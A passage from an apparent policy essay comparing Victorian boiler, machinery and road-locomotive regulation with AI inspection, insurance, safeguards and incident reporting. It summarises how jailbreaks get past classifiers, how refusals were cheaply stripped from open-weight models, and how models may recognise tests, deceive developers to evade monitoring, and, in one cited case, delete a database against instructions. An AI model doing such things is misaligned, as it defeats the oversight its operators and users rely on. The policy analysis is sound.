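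Marten's figures are hard to reconcile with the first reason. Only 8 of his 219 explosions had external or uncertain causes, and he thought regular examination would have found nearly all the other faults. Yet he opposed compulsory inspection, arguing that engineers still disagreed about why boilers burst and that spreading accurate information would do more good than forcing inspection on owners who did not believe in it. His company sold voluntary inspections, so a government service would have competed with it, but a law requiring owners to hire private inspectors would have brought it customers.

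The argument about responsibility was more serious, and Fairbairn had used it against insurance. In the debate on Burt's proposals, the MP Joseph Cowen replied that Parliament had heard the same warning about mines, ships and factories, and that their owners had become more careful after inspection began. Boiler insurance gave his reply some support, because insured owners had handed over both the examination and part of the financial risk, yet their boilers exploded less often than uninsured ones.

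By the end of the century, members of the Manchester association themselves backed a bill for compulsory inspection, provided that private bodies carried it out. Fenwick wanted a government department to control the inspectors, because it would not depend on boiler owners for business. The law that followed let private bodies do the inspecting, as the association's members wanted. From 1902 the owner of a factory boiler had to have a competent person examine it at least every fourteen months, and insurance companies carried out many of the examinations.

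### France and the United States

France regulated boilers before they became common. In 1823 it had only about 200 steam engines, none of which had yet caused an accident. The government required safety valves out of the workers' reach and plugs that melted if the steam became too hot, and sent mining engineers to inspect every boiler once a year. An official instruction printed in the Annales des Mines required them to test each boiler at five times its working pressure and then fix a stamp to it. In Britain, as Fressoz points out, a similar rule would have required changes to thousands of existing boilers or, if it exempted them, given their owners an unfair advantage over newcomers.

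In 1828 a French circular set the minimum thickness of the metal by formula:

*t* = 0.018 × *d* × (*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the plate thickness, *d* is the boiler's diameter and *n* is the steam pressure in atmospheres. The results are realistic if *t* is in millimetres and *d* is in centimetres. With those units, a boiler one metre in diameter, working at 5 atmospheres, needed plates 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 millimetres thick.

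The formula subtracts 1 from the pressure because the air outside the boiler pushes inward at one atmosphere. Wider boilers need thicker metal because the same pressure puts more tension on their walls, so a boiler two metres wide needed walls 17.4 millimetres thick. The extra 3 millimetres presumably allowed for wear.

The French standard was meant to let a boiler withstand ten times its working pressure, while the Manchester association recommended a factor of five. The thicker metal of French boilers took longer to corrode to a dangerous point, but somebody still had to notice the corrosion. Fressoz thinks British insurers were better at noticing it. They made five visits a year, including one inside the boiler, while French mining engineers made one and looked only at the outside. After an explosion, the French engineers also tended to blame the workers, because a neglected boiler reflected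 badly on their own inspection.

French manufacturers complained that the rule held them back. The evidence for this is weak, since boiler-makers blamed their higher prices on more expensive materials and smaller workshops. Fressoz argues that the rule probably encouraged an important invention, Julien Belleville's boiler, which heated water in narrow tubes. Its formula required less than 4 millimetres of metal for a tube 10 centimetres wide at 5 atmospheres.

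France abolished the thickness rule and the yearly visits by mining engineers in 1865. From 1880 a decree again required boilers to be examined yearly, inside and out, but did not specify who should do it. By then the British and French systems had become much more alike.

The United States regulated boilers on passenger boats but, for most of the century, not those on land. The first steamboat Act followed the explosion of the *Moselle* at Cincinnati in 1838, which left about 150 people dead or missing. It barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from becoming an inspector, which excluded most of the people who understood boilers. The Act of 1852 added licences for engineers but still left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and was carrying far too many passengers, exploded on the Mississippi, killing an estimated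 1,700 or more people. The Act of 1871 finally put inspection under a single national service.

### Did inspection prevent explosions?

In the 1860s about 6 boilers in every 10,000 exploded each year in both Britain and France. Among British boilers that insurers inspected, the rate was about 2 in 10,000. If inspectors covered 20% of British boilers, the rate for the others must have been about 7 in 10,000 (20% of 2 plus 80% of 7 is 6). Nobody had counted Britain's boilers, so all these rates are approximate.

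One company's record was similar. Burt told the Commons that the National Boiler Insurance Company had one explosion a year for every 7,080 boilers, compared with one for every 2,000 nationally. The company's inspectors had pointed out defects before five of its six explosions.

Fressoz credits the insurers with reducing the danger as their business grew. Bartrip is more cautious, and cites evidence that the firms that paid for inspection already kept their boilers in good order. Boilers also improved as makers adopted mild steel from 1865 and machine riveting in the 1870s.

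If inspection made no difference and merely attracted careful owners, its spread would not have changed the national rate. If it caused the whole gap between 7 and 2, the national rate should have fallen to about 4.5 by the 1880s, when insurers covered about half of Britain's boilers. Fressoz gives these rates for 1882–92:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per 10,000 boilers a year |
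|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The British figure of 4.9 is close to the prediction, but the French rate had also fallen, from about 6 to 4.8, although private inspectors covered fewer boilers there. Better materials, which both countries had, could explain much of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because France had brought back yearly examinations in 1880. British counting had also changed. After the Act of 1882, officials recorded about 70 explosions a year, while an insurer's history lists about 40 a year for the early 1880s. James Bryce, the President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in 1895 that the rate was the same as in 1871, about one in 2,000, but admitted that he had no certain information on the number of boilers (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 June 1895 vol 34 c1383*).

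In 1869 the Britannia ironworks at Bradley, near Wolverhampton, had six boilers, some of them insured by Marten's company. An uninsured one exploded and killed eight men. *Edward Bindon Marten* (Jordan, 2022) quotes Marten's evidence that anyone who walked round inside the bottom of the boiler could easily have seen the corrosion. All six boilers had the same owner, so his general carefulness cannot explain why that one burst, though this is only one case.

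Germany had the lowest rate in the table. Its states made boiler inspection compulsory and let owners' associations, the forerunners of today's TÜV testing companies, inspect their members' boilers. Because every owner had to take part, the low rate cannot be the result of only careful owners volunteering for inspection. The American rate was about four times the British rate. Fressoz attributes part of the difference to sawmills scattered through the forests, which used poor machinery with little supervision, and notes that the main American boiler insurer attracted few customers.

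The evidence suggests that inspection prevented many explosions, though it probably does not explain all of the difference between 7 and 2. Its main failure in Britain was that the owners who most needed an inspector could go without one.

### Inspecting AI

Developers of the most powerful AI models have begun to let outsiders test the models, mostly on the developers' own terms. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI shared more than usual, including the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, but its legal and communications staff had the right to approve METR's report before publication. Evaluators in this position have the same problem as the insurer at Redcar, because they may lose their access if they press a developer too hard.

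The law has done little to change this. S.B. 1047 would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but S.B. 53, which replaced it, mainly requires them to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The EU's voluntary code on the safety of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further, though Meta refused to sign it. Companies that sign agree to independent testing of models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

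Auditors also need enough access to find hidden faults. A boiler inspector who watched only the pressure gauge would have missed the rust, and an evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model has a similarly limited view. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched an institute to promote audits of AI developers. It proposes several levels of assurance, from short reviews with limited access to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to mislead the auditor.

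Some faults an AI auditor would look for resemble a brick on a boiler's safety valve. Companies can leave model weights poorly protected, skip a planned test to meet a launch date, or run agents without anyone monitoring them. An inspector with access to records and staff could find these faults today. The break-in at Hugging Face took place during OpenAI's testing, so inspectors would need to visit while companies are developing and testing their systems, not only when they release them.

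An AI model is much harder to inspect than a boiler. Marten could link nearly every boiler explosion to a fault that somebody could have seen or measured. Researchers have no comparable list of faults for AI, and a model that recognises a test may pass it and still be dangerous, as a corroded boiler could pass the cold-water test. An auditor's approval of a model should therefore carry less weight than an engineer's approval of a boiler.

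Burt called a proposal to let each steam user choose his own inspector "little better than a farce". Lawmakers could avoid the problem by having a public body assign auditors to AI developers, who would still pay for them. The auditors would need a legal right of access, and a regulator would need the power to act on what they found. Otherwise, warnings could be ignored, as they were in five of the National company's six explosions.

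### Insuring AI

Insurers could supply inspectors without a new government agency, and some are trying to. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI products that perform badly. A policy might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched the same year, combines a safety standard, audits and insurance for AI agents, much as the boiler companies combined inspection with cover.

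Other insurers have tried to avoid covering AI. In November 2025 it emerged that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their policies.

Boilers were easy to insure for four reasons. They exploded about 48 times a year in the 1860s, often enough to give insurers a record. An explosion in Leeds did not make one in Bristol more likely. Insurers could put a price on the damage, and engineers knew what usually caused explosions.

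The second condition, independence, matters most for AI. An insurer that charges 3 shillings a year for £300 of cover on each of 10,000 inspected boilers would collect £1,500 and expect two explosions, which would cost £600. It would lose money only if six or more boilers burst in a year, which would happen about once in 60 years if explosions were independent.

Now suppose that 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that a fault in it affects all of them at once. If this happens on average once in 5,000 years, each business faces the same risk as each boiler owner, and the average cost to the insurer is still £600 a year. But the insurer has to pay £3 million at once, which is 2,000 years of premiums. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could pay for a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not for a mistake by an AI provider that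 caused thousands of losses together.

AI harms meet the four conditions to very different degrees:

| Harm | Frequent? | Independent? | Measurable? | Known way to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a customer the wrong price or policy | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| An agent deletes data or makes a wrong payment | Increasingly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Software rejects job applicants unfairly | Probably | No, one program judges thousands | Hard to detect | Partly |
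| Authors sue over training data | No | No, one practice affects them all | Yes | Yes |
| A user dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot | Few known cases | Partly | Only roughly | Poorly understood |
| A model helps somebody make a biological weapon | No | No | No | Poorly understood |

Chatbots' wrong answers to customers are the AI failures most like boiler accidents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. Losses like this are small and easy to value, and a company can measure how often its chatbot makes mistakes. AI agents are becoming insurable as they cause a growing number of ordinary accidents. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it to make no changes.

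Copyright claims are not independent of one another. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single case about its own conduct, which covered about 500,000 pirated books. The worst harms from AI fail all four conditions. An insurer has no record from which to price them, cannot spread the cost over many unrelated customers, and would go bankrupt before it had paid the victims. Any policy it did sell would cover far less than the possible damage, so it would have little reason to pay for thorough inspection, just as the Victorian insurer with £100 at stake had little reason to.

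Insurance can therefore improve the everyday reliability of AI products, but lawmakers should not expect it to lead to inspections aimed at preventing catastrophe. The British rule of 1902 is a better model because it required boilers to be examined whether or not their owners had bought insurance. A similar rule for AI would apply to the few developers whose models could cause great harm.

Insurance has an advantage over most of the rules on poisons because it acts on the user of a product and does not depend on the seller. A boiler insurer dealt with the mill owner, no matter who had made the boiler. Similarly, an insurer can inspect how a hospital or bank uses an open-weight model without the developer's help. It has no influence over someone who runs the model at home without insurance.

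## Guards on machines and limits on their use

Some Victorian machines were dangerous even when they had no faults for inspectors to find. Workers could fall into moving parts, so Parliament required guards over those parts. Steam engines on the road frightened horses, so Parliament limited how people drove them. A guard protects a worker who isn't paying attention, as long as nobody removes it. A limit on use works only while people obey it, but it applies to every user, whoever made the machine.

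### Fencing in the mills

The Factory Act of 1844 required whoever ran a textile mill, its "occupier", to fence the dangerous parts of the machinery and keep the fences on while the machinery was moving. Mills also had to hang up a notice listing those parts. An article from the 1850s, reprinted by Dickens Journals Online, quotes the start of the notice, which lists every flywheel, hoist and shaft and every part of a steam engine or water-wheel. According to the article, owners who had not fenced these parts were advertising their offence to their own workers.

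Factory inspectors enforced the Act by prosecuting occupiers before magistrates, but the fines were low. The same article complained that "the price of life is twenty pounds".

Some Lancashire owners also disputed the meaning of "securely fenced". They argued that a shaft high above the floor needed no fence because nobody could reach it. But a loose strap could catch a worker's clothes and drag him up to the shaft. The writer Harriet Martineau took the owners' side and, according to Dickens Journals Online, wanted discussion to wait until the Court of Queen's Bench had settled the point. In 1856 Parliament narrowed the duty to shafts that women, young people and children were likely to touch, and let owners take disputes about other shafts to arbitration.

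### Threshing machines and chaff-cutters

These rules did not apply to farms, where steam engines drove threshing machines. The machines beat the grain out of the straw with a drum that turned several hundred times a minute, and workers fed them through an open mouth on top. A labourer's wife in Suffolk, aged 63, reeled while feeding one and lost her arm, according to an 1856 newspaper report transcribed by the Foxearth and District Local History Society.

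In 1875 the Home Secretary, Richard Cross, told the Commons how many people had been killed by farm machinery. Hansard records 78 deaths in 1870, 64 in 1871, 70 in 1872 and 68 in 1873. The average of 70 a year is almost the same as for boiler explosions in the 1860s. Cross declined to hold a special inquiry.

A bill of 1873 would have made owners fence the drum or pay £10. Its sponsor, Lord Morley, told the Lords that unfenced machines had injured 12 women and children the year before (Hansard). An 1877 bill proposed a fine of 40 shillings. One MP thought the common law was enough, and another asked whether turnip-crushers would need an Act of their own. Cross replied that injured labourers were generally too poor to sue. Mitchell Henry objected that the bill required fencing only so far as was "reasonably practicable" with the efficient working of the machine, and he expected one magistrate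 to dismiss a case that another would have upheld (Hansard).

The 1877 bill ran out of time, but a similar one reached the Lords in 1878. Lord Walsingham explained that most accidents happened when men standing on top of the machine kicked the last loose corn towards the mouth instead of sweeping it with a broom. The safest remedy was a device that fed the corn in automatically, but it cost about £20. A simple rail or fence cost 15 to 20 shillings, at most a twentieth as much, and Walsingham hoped it would prevent 60 or 70% of accidents. He chose the cheap guard because farmers would have fought the expensive one. The bill left out Scotland and Ireland, apparently because of opposition in the Commons the year before (Hansard).

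The Threshing Machines Act passed that year. Parliament had no farm inspectors to enforce it, and the Act did not regulate manufacturers, though a few manufacturers would have been much easier to check than thousands of farms. The earlier bills had proposed fines for owners and, in 1877, for whoever was in charge of the machine, so a manufacturer could go on selling machines without guards. Factory law had the same gap until 1937, when it became an offence to sell certain new machines with exposed parts.

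Walsingham said that a "very short supplementary Act" could deal with chaff-cutters, which chopped hay and straw for animal feed, but Parliament took 19 years to pass one. In 1893 an MP told the Home Secretary that steam chaff-cutters now caused many more accidents than threshing machines (Hansard). This may mean that the threshing guards had worked, or only that chaff-cutters were more common. A bill that summer would have required safety devices, but the Chaff-Cutting Machines (Accidents) Act did not pass until 1897. It required power-driven machines to have a device that stopped the rollers from pulling a worker's hand into the knives.

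### The red flag

By 1860 most steam vehicles on British roads were traction engines, heavy machines that hauled loads and powered farm equipment. Their makers wanted a clear right to use the roads, and the Locomotive Act of 1861 provided one. But the engines frightened horses, blocked narrow lanes and caused fatal accidents. In 1865 Parliament cut the speed limits by more than half and required a crew of three. One of them had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders, signal the driver to stop when necessary, and help horses past. At 4 miles an hour, 60 yards gave about 30 seconds' warning.

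| Act | Speed limit in the country and in towns | Person in front |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 and 5 mph | None |
| 1865 | 4 and 2 mph | 60 yards ahead, with a red flag |
| 1878 (England) | 4 and 2 mph | 20 yards ahead, no flag required |
| 1896 (vehicles under 3 tons) | 14 mph, or less by regulation | None |
| 1898 (heavier engines) | 4 and 2 mph | A helper, who need not walk in front |

In England, Parliament dropped the red flag rule for road locomotives in 1878, although popular accounts say it lasted until 1896. Section 29 of the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* still required someone to walk ahead of the engine and help horses, but cut the distance to 20 yards and did not mention a flag. The same Act let counties charge up to £10 a year for a licence and ban engines from the roads for up to eight hours a day. Some counties went beyond their powers and kept the flag through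 byelaws. West Sussex wanted a second man with a flag behind the engine.

The 1896 Act exempted a vehicle from all these rules if it weighed under three tons unladen, pulled no more than one other vehicle and gave off no visible smoke or vapour except by accident. An exempt vehicle still needed a bell or similar device, and a lamp at night. Parliament also let the Local Government Board, a government department, set a speed limit below 14 miles an hour, and the Board chose 12.

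Heavy engines stayed under the old speed limits. In 1916, *The Law of Locomotives*, a guide for owners from the trade magazine Commercial Motor, still listed these as 4 and 2 miles an hour. Drivers also still had to stop at once if anyone in charge of a horse raised a hand.

### Did the Acts cost Britain the motor car?

Critics have long blamed the Locomotive Acts for Britain's late start in making cars. Karl Benz patented his car in Germany in 1886, and French companies were selling cars by the early 1890s. In England, a car legally needed a crew of three and could go no faster than the crew member who walked in front. At walking pace, a drive from London to Brighton would have taken more than 12 hours, compared with about four at 14 miles an hour. In January 1896 magistrates fined Walter Arnold, who sold Benz cars, for driving through a Kent village at 8 miles an hour, four times the limit.

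Parliament passed the strict rules of 1865 partly in response to accidents. Some writers also attribute them to lobbying by railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade, which both had a motive, but this is disputed. The lobbying for the 1896 Act is easier to trace. Harry Lawson, one of the Act's main promoters, had bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents in 1895, and they would be worth far more once people could use cars. Sir David Salomons, who founded an association to promote motor vehicles, spent many hours advising officials on the new law.

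The evidence suggests that the Acts delayed the British car industry but did not make it lose a lead. Britain led in steam carriages in the 1830s, but these disappeared from the roads long before 1861. Between 1861 and 1865 the law allowed 10 miles an hour, yet only a few people built light steam vehicles. The English flag rule ended eight years before Benz's patent, so it can't have held back the petrol car, although the speed limits and the requirement for a walking attendant could have.

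Britain also recovered fairly quickly. By 1913 it made more motor vehicles than Germany, which had invented the petrol car and had no such Act, though fewer than France and far fewer than the United States, where some states had passed flag laws. The Acts probably cost British manufacturers several years, mainly between about 1890 and 1896. They may also have discouraged some inventors from building anything, but nobody can know how many.

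The main mistake in the Acts was their definition of a locomotive. Parliament wrote the rules for engines of 12 to 14 tons but applied them to any self-propelled vehicle, so they also covered one-ton cars. The cost threshold in S.B. 1047 would similarly have become outdated as technology changed, but it would have exempted new models.

### Guards on AI models

Providers guard AI models in two main ways. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model answers. In early 2025 Anthropic tested its classifiers against 10,000 computer-generated attempts to trick a Claude model into giving forbidden answers. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The first version added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. By January 2026 the company had a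 version that added about 1%, so competitors would find it much harder to argue that such guards cost too much.

The provider of a hosted model runs these guards on its own computers, so customers can try to get around them but can't remove them. The user of an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers and undo the training. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The following year another group found that refusals in 13 open models depended on a single pattern in the model's internal calculations. They could delete the pattern without further training and with little effect on the models' other abilities.

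A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In August 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and Britain's AI Security Institute trained models on text after filtering out material related to biological weapons. The models did not learn the subject even after further training on about 300 million words and word-pieces of such material, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if the user supplied it, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. The models were also small, so the method may be less effective for a large model that can work out the missing information.

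Lawmakers could require developers to test open-weight models with their guards removed, since some users will remove them. OpenAI did this voluntarily before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell below the level it considers highly dangerous. Requiring such tests would mean judging a model by the danger it poses without guards, which Victorian lawmakers failed to do with threshing machines.

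The law is less clear about people who remove a model's safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Making a model stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The one-third threshold suits companies that adapt a model for ordinary business, but it misses the modification most likely to make a model dangerous. A better rule would also cover anyone who deliberately removes safeguards and distributes the result, however little computing that took.

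### Limits on particular uses

A limit on use can cover open-weight models because it applies to what people do, whichever model they use. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI, including most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists there can still use AI for administrative work.

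These bans are narrower than the 1865 Act, which slowed every engine on every road. The 1896 Act was also more precise because it allowed local rules against using vehicles to haul loads in crowded streets. By restricting a particular use, lawmakers can deal with a known danger without limiting a general-purpose model's other uses.

It is hard to find out who is breaking the rule. Anyone on the road could see an engine without its flagman, but a job applicant usually can't tell that software has judged her expression in a video interview. Companies can also avoid a ban by describing a product differently. A chatbot sold as a friend or wellness coach may do much the same as one sold as a therapist.

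### People as flag-bearers

The modern equivalent of the flag-bearer is the person who supervises an AI system. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be designed so that an overseer can understand their limits, ignore their results and stop them. Businesses that use these systems must appoint overseers with the necessary training and authority. For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally check a match before anyone acts on it. These duties now begin in December 2027. In California, health insurers may use AI to review claims under a law in force since January 2025, but only a doctor or another licensed professional can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

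The flag-bearer had a simple job. He could see a horse before the engine reached it, and the driver had to stop when he signalled. An AI supervisor often has to judge a complicated recommendation with less information than the system used, and may have little time to do it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 refusals in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The program involved was much simpler than today's AI, but the doctors could not have read the files at that speed.

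Supervisors can also lose the skill they need. A Polish study published in 2025 followed doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before the AI arrived to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

A person who has to approve every step also limits the machine to human speed, as the man on foot did. If an AI agent takes an action every 10 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, three people would have to work full-time to keep up. But a company is more likely to employ one person, who will approve most actions without reading them.

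A guard can make supervision manageable by reducing the number of decisions a person has to make. In October 2025 Anthropic described a "sandbox" for its coding agent, which lets the agent work freely but only within certain files and websites. The company found that the sandbox cut requests for permission by 84% in its own use. Supervisors can then concentrate on the actions that matter, such as deleting data or sending money. A law on human supervision should therefore specify which decisions need a person and how long a proper check takes. Regulators should also look at how often supervisors overrule the system. If a supervisor never does, it may be because the system is excellent or because the supervisor has stopped checking.

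### Review and expiry dates

Lawmakers often propose expiry dates to keep rules from going out of date. The Locomotive Act of 1865 had one, and Part II of the 1878 Act was to last only as long as the older Act did. The expiry date did not force MPs to reconsider the 1865 Act, because Parliament renewed it as one line in a yearly bill that extended many temporary laws together. Hansard lists the Act in the bills of 1897, 1902 and 1912, and it was still up for renewal in 1922.

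Specific numerical limits also lasted a long time. The 14-ton weight limit set in 1878 stayed in the statute until the *Roads Act, 1920* replaced it with weights set by regulation for each class of engine.

The Chaff-Cutting Machines Act had no expiry date, and Ireland did not repeal it until 2005 (Irish Statute Book, 2025). In 1977 a member of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, asked which department was responsible for it, and was told that none was, though the authorities could still prosecute offenders (Oireachtas, *Chaff-Cutting Machines Act*, 1977). The following year a member said it was apparently the only Irish law on farm safety and complained that it was out of print (*Farm Safety Legislation*, 1978). The Minister for Justice replied that it seemed to concern machines no longer in use, and pointed to road traffic regulations on safety frames for tractors (Oireachtas).

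The old guard law did little harm because nobody used the machines it covered any more, but it did not cover newer ones. The old limit on use did more damage because it applied to cars, which lawmakers had never imagined when they passed it. Expiry dates are therefore more useful for limits on use than for guard laws, which need regular review so that they cover new dangers.

The AI Act relies mainly on review. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Its power to amend the high-risk list and the compute threshold lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Renewal is therefore even easier than adding a line to a yearly bill. Legislators who want an expiry date to make a difference should require a separate vote to renew each law, with a report on the harm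 it has prevented and the products it has come to cover since it passed.

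## Accident inquiries and liability

Guards and limits on use made some accidents less likely, but Parliament still had to decide who would investigate accidents and who would pay for them. Until 1882, the only official inquiry into a factory boiler explosion was usually a coroner's inquest, and the injured mostly bore the cost themselves.

### Why inquests taught so little

A coroner could hold an inquest only if somebody had died, and before 1882 no official had to examine a boiler explosion that killed nobody. Such an explosion could be as instructive as a fatal one, since a corroded plate might injure no one or kill a dozen people. In 1884, by an insurer's count, 37 boilers exploded and killed 24 people, so at least 13 of the explosions killed nobody.

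After a death, the jury depended on its witnesses, and Fairbairn told the select committee of 1870 that most witnesses knew even less about boilers than the jurors. A verdict of accidental death then closed the matter. Fairbairn complained that owners often took such a verdict "as a licence for a repetition of neglect".

An engineer could have explained the cause, but coroners had no reliable way to pay one. Parliament had provided fees for medical witnesses in 1836 but not for engineers. Bartrip found several coroners' requests in the Home Office files, and the answers varied:

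- In 1869 jurors at an Oxford inquest wanted a scientific investigation of an explosion at Sutton Courtenay. The coroner told them he had no authority to pay for it.
- In April 1870 the Portsmouth coroner asked for an engineer, and the Board of Trade sent its surveyor from Southampton.
- In October 1870 the Barnstaple coroner asked for the same help. The Home Office refused to recommend payment because it had no authority over boilers.
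- A month later it told the Durham coroner that he was the best judge of whether he needed experts, but suggested that he call two.

In 1869 the Manchester Steam Users' Association proposed that every coroner be required to use two engineers with no connection to the works, partly because inquests usually blamed the stoker. The association also wanted to head off a bill for government inspection, but its criticism of inquests was fair.

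### The Boiler Explosions Act 1882

The select committee recommended in 1871 that the government should investigate every explosion, whether or not anyone had died, and report to Parliament each year. Bills to carry out its main proposals failed in 1871 and 1872. Parliament finally acted after the Batley disaster, and the *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* set up this procedure:

1. The owner or user had to notify the Board of Trade within 24 hours, or pay a fine of up to £20. The notice gave the place, day and hour, the number of dead and injured, what the boiler was used for, and which part had failed. A printed form also asked for the working pressure and the name of any association that had last inspected or insured the boiler.
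2. The Board could appoint one or more "competent and independent" engineers to make a preliminary inquiry.
3. The Board could also order a formal investigation in open court, at or near the scene. At least two commissioners ran it, including an engineer who specialised in boilers and a lawyer.
4. The investigators reported to the Board, which had to publish every report. A formal court also had to state the causes and include the evidence.

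Both kinds of investigator could enter buildings, summon witnesses, examine them on oath and demand documents. The court could make anyone it had summoned pay the costs, so a careless owner might have to pay for the inquiry into his boiler.

The Act excluded household boilers and those in government service, in mines and on certificated steamships. A second Act in 1890 extended it to mines and British ships. The Board could also choose not to investigate. Above all, the Act applied only after an explosion. It did not provide for inspection, and MPs defeated an amendment that would have required certificates for boiler-minders. One MP objected that the Board was already investigating some explosions and that the country needed inspection instead.

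The Board published yearly reports from 1884, but Bartrip finds that they mostly described individual explosions and offered few general lessons or proposals. Deaths had begun to decline long before the Act. They fell from 37 in 1882 to 24 in 1884, then rose to 33 in 1885. The clearest gain was a better count of explosions. Union-backed bills for compulsory inspection, certificates or insurance failed throughout the 1880s, and examination of factory boilers became compulsory only twenty years after the Act.

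### Who paid for accidents

The oldest remedy was the deodand. When an object caused a death, the coroner's jury valued it and the owner forfeited that sum, even if he was not at fault. By the nineteenth century the money might go to the victim's family. Charles Trimmer, a factory sub-inspector, told MPs in 1840 that juries rarely imposed deodands on machinery. He knew of one of £10 after a boiler explosion, too little to make an owner more careful.

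In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, also called Lord Campbell's Act. Until then the right to sue had died with the victim, but the new Act let the family claim compensation from whoever had wrongfully caused the death. The family could win much more than a deodand, but it had to prove fault and pay for a lawsuit. In 1871 the engineer John Ravenhill told the select committee that he had not heard of any lawsuit against a steam user under the Act.

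Injured workers had further obstacles. Suppose a boiler-minder put a brick on the safety valve and the explosion scalded a weaver. If she sued the mill owner, he had three possible defences:

- Common employment: the minder worked for the same employer, and the law treated a fellow worker's carelessness as an ordinary risk of the job.
- Accepted risk: if she had known the boiler was dangerous and gone on working there, she had agreed to the danger.
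- Contributory negligence: if her own carelessness had helped to cause the injury, she got nothing, however careless the owner had been.

To overcome the first defence, she had to show that the owner himself had been negligent, which was rarely possible in a large mill where other people ran the boilers. A boiler-maker told the committee of 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt". The first defence grew out of *Priestley v. Fowler* (1837), the first recorded High Court case in which an employee sued his master over an injury at work. Lord Abinger ruled against the worker, partly because he feared what the opposite decision would cost employers.

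That committee wanted to abolish the defence of common employment and reverse the burden of proof, so that the user of a burst boiler would have to show that the cause was beyond his control. Parliament did neither. The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 removed the defence only in certain cases, such as when a supervisor had been careless or when someone responsible for the machinery had neglected a defect. It limited compensation to three years' earnings, or about £156 for a worker on £1 a week. The other two defences survived. The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 made employers in factories, mines and some other dangerous industries pay for most injuries without proof of fault.

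### Why inquiries and liability worked together

After 1880 a weaver injured by a boiler had a better right to sue, but she still needed evidence that somebody had neglected it. From 1882 a government engineer might provide that evidence at public expense. Delegates at the Trades Union Congress of 1881 heard that the boiler bill would "fix ascertained neglect upon the responsible parties". This prospect was the main reason union leaders in Parliament supported the bill, even though it lacked the certificates they had wanted.

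Liability also made the inquiries matter more to mill owners, because a published report could embarrass them and might also cost them money if a worker's lawyer could use it. Bartrip includes the Employers' Liability Act among the possible reasons for the fall in deaths.

The combination also gave owners a reason to hide accidents, because a single claim could cost over seven times the maximum fine for failing to report one. This was a minor problem with boilers, since neighbours would have heard the explosion, but it is a much bigger problem with AI.

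### Reporting AI incidents

California's S.B. 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The California State Assembly's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
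- The developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary code of 2025 adds deadlines. The table compares these rules with the 1882 Act.

| | Boiler Explosions Act | S.B. 53 | EU AI Act and code |
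|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any explosion of a covered boiler | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Serious incidents, including major cyberattacks |
| Deadline | 24 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Publication | Every investigator's report | Anonymised yearly summary | None required |
| Maximum fine | £20 | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

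New York's law requires reports within 72 hours, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a reporting law for the most powerful models. California's first yearly summary is due in January 2027, so the state had published none by early December 2026. The public learns about incidents mostly from companies and journalists. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

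### The break-in at Hugging Face

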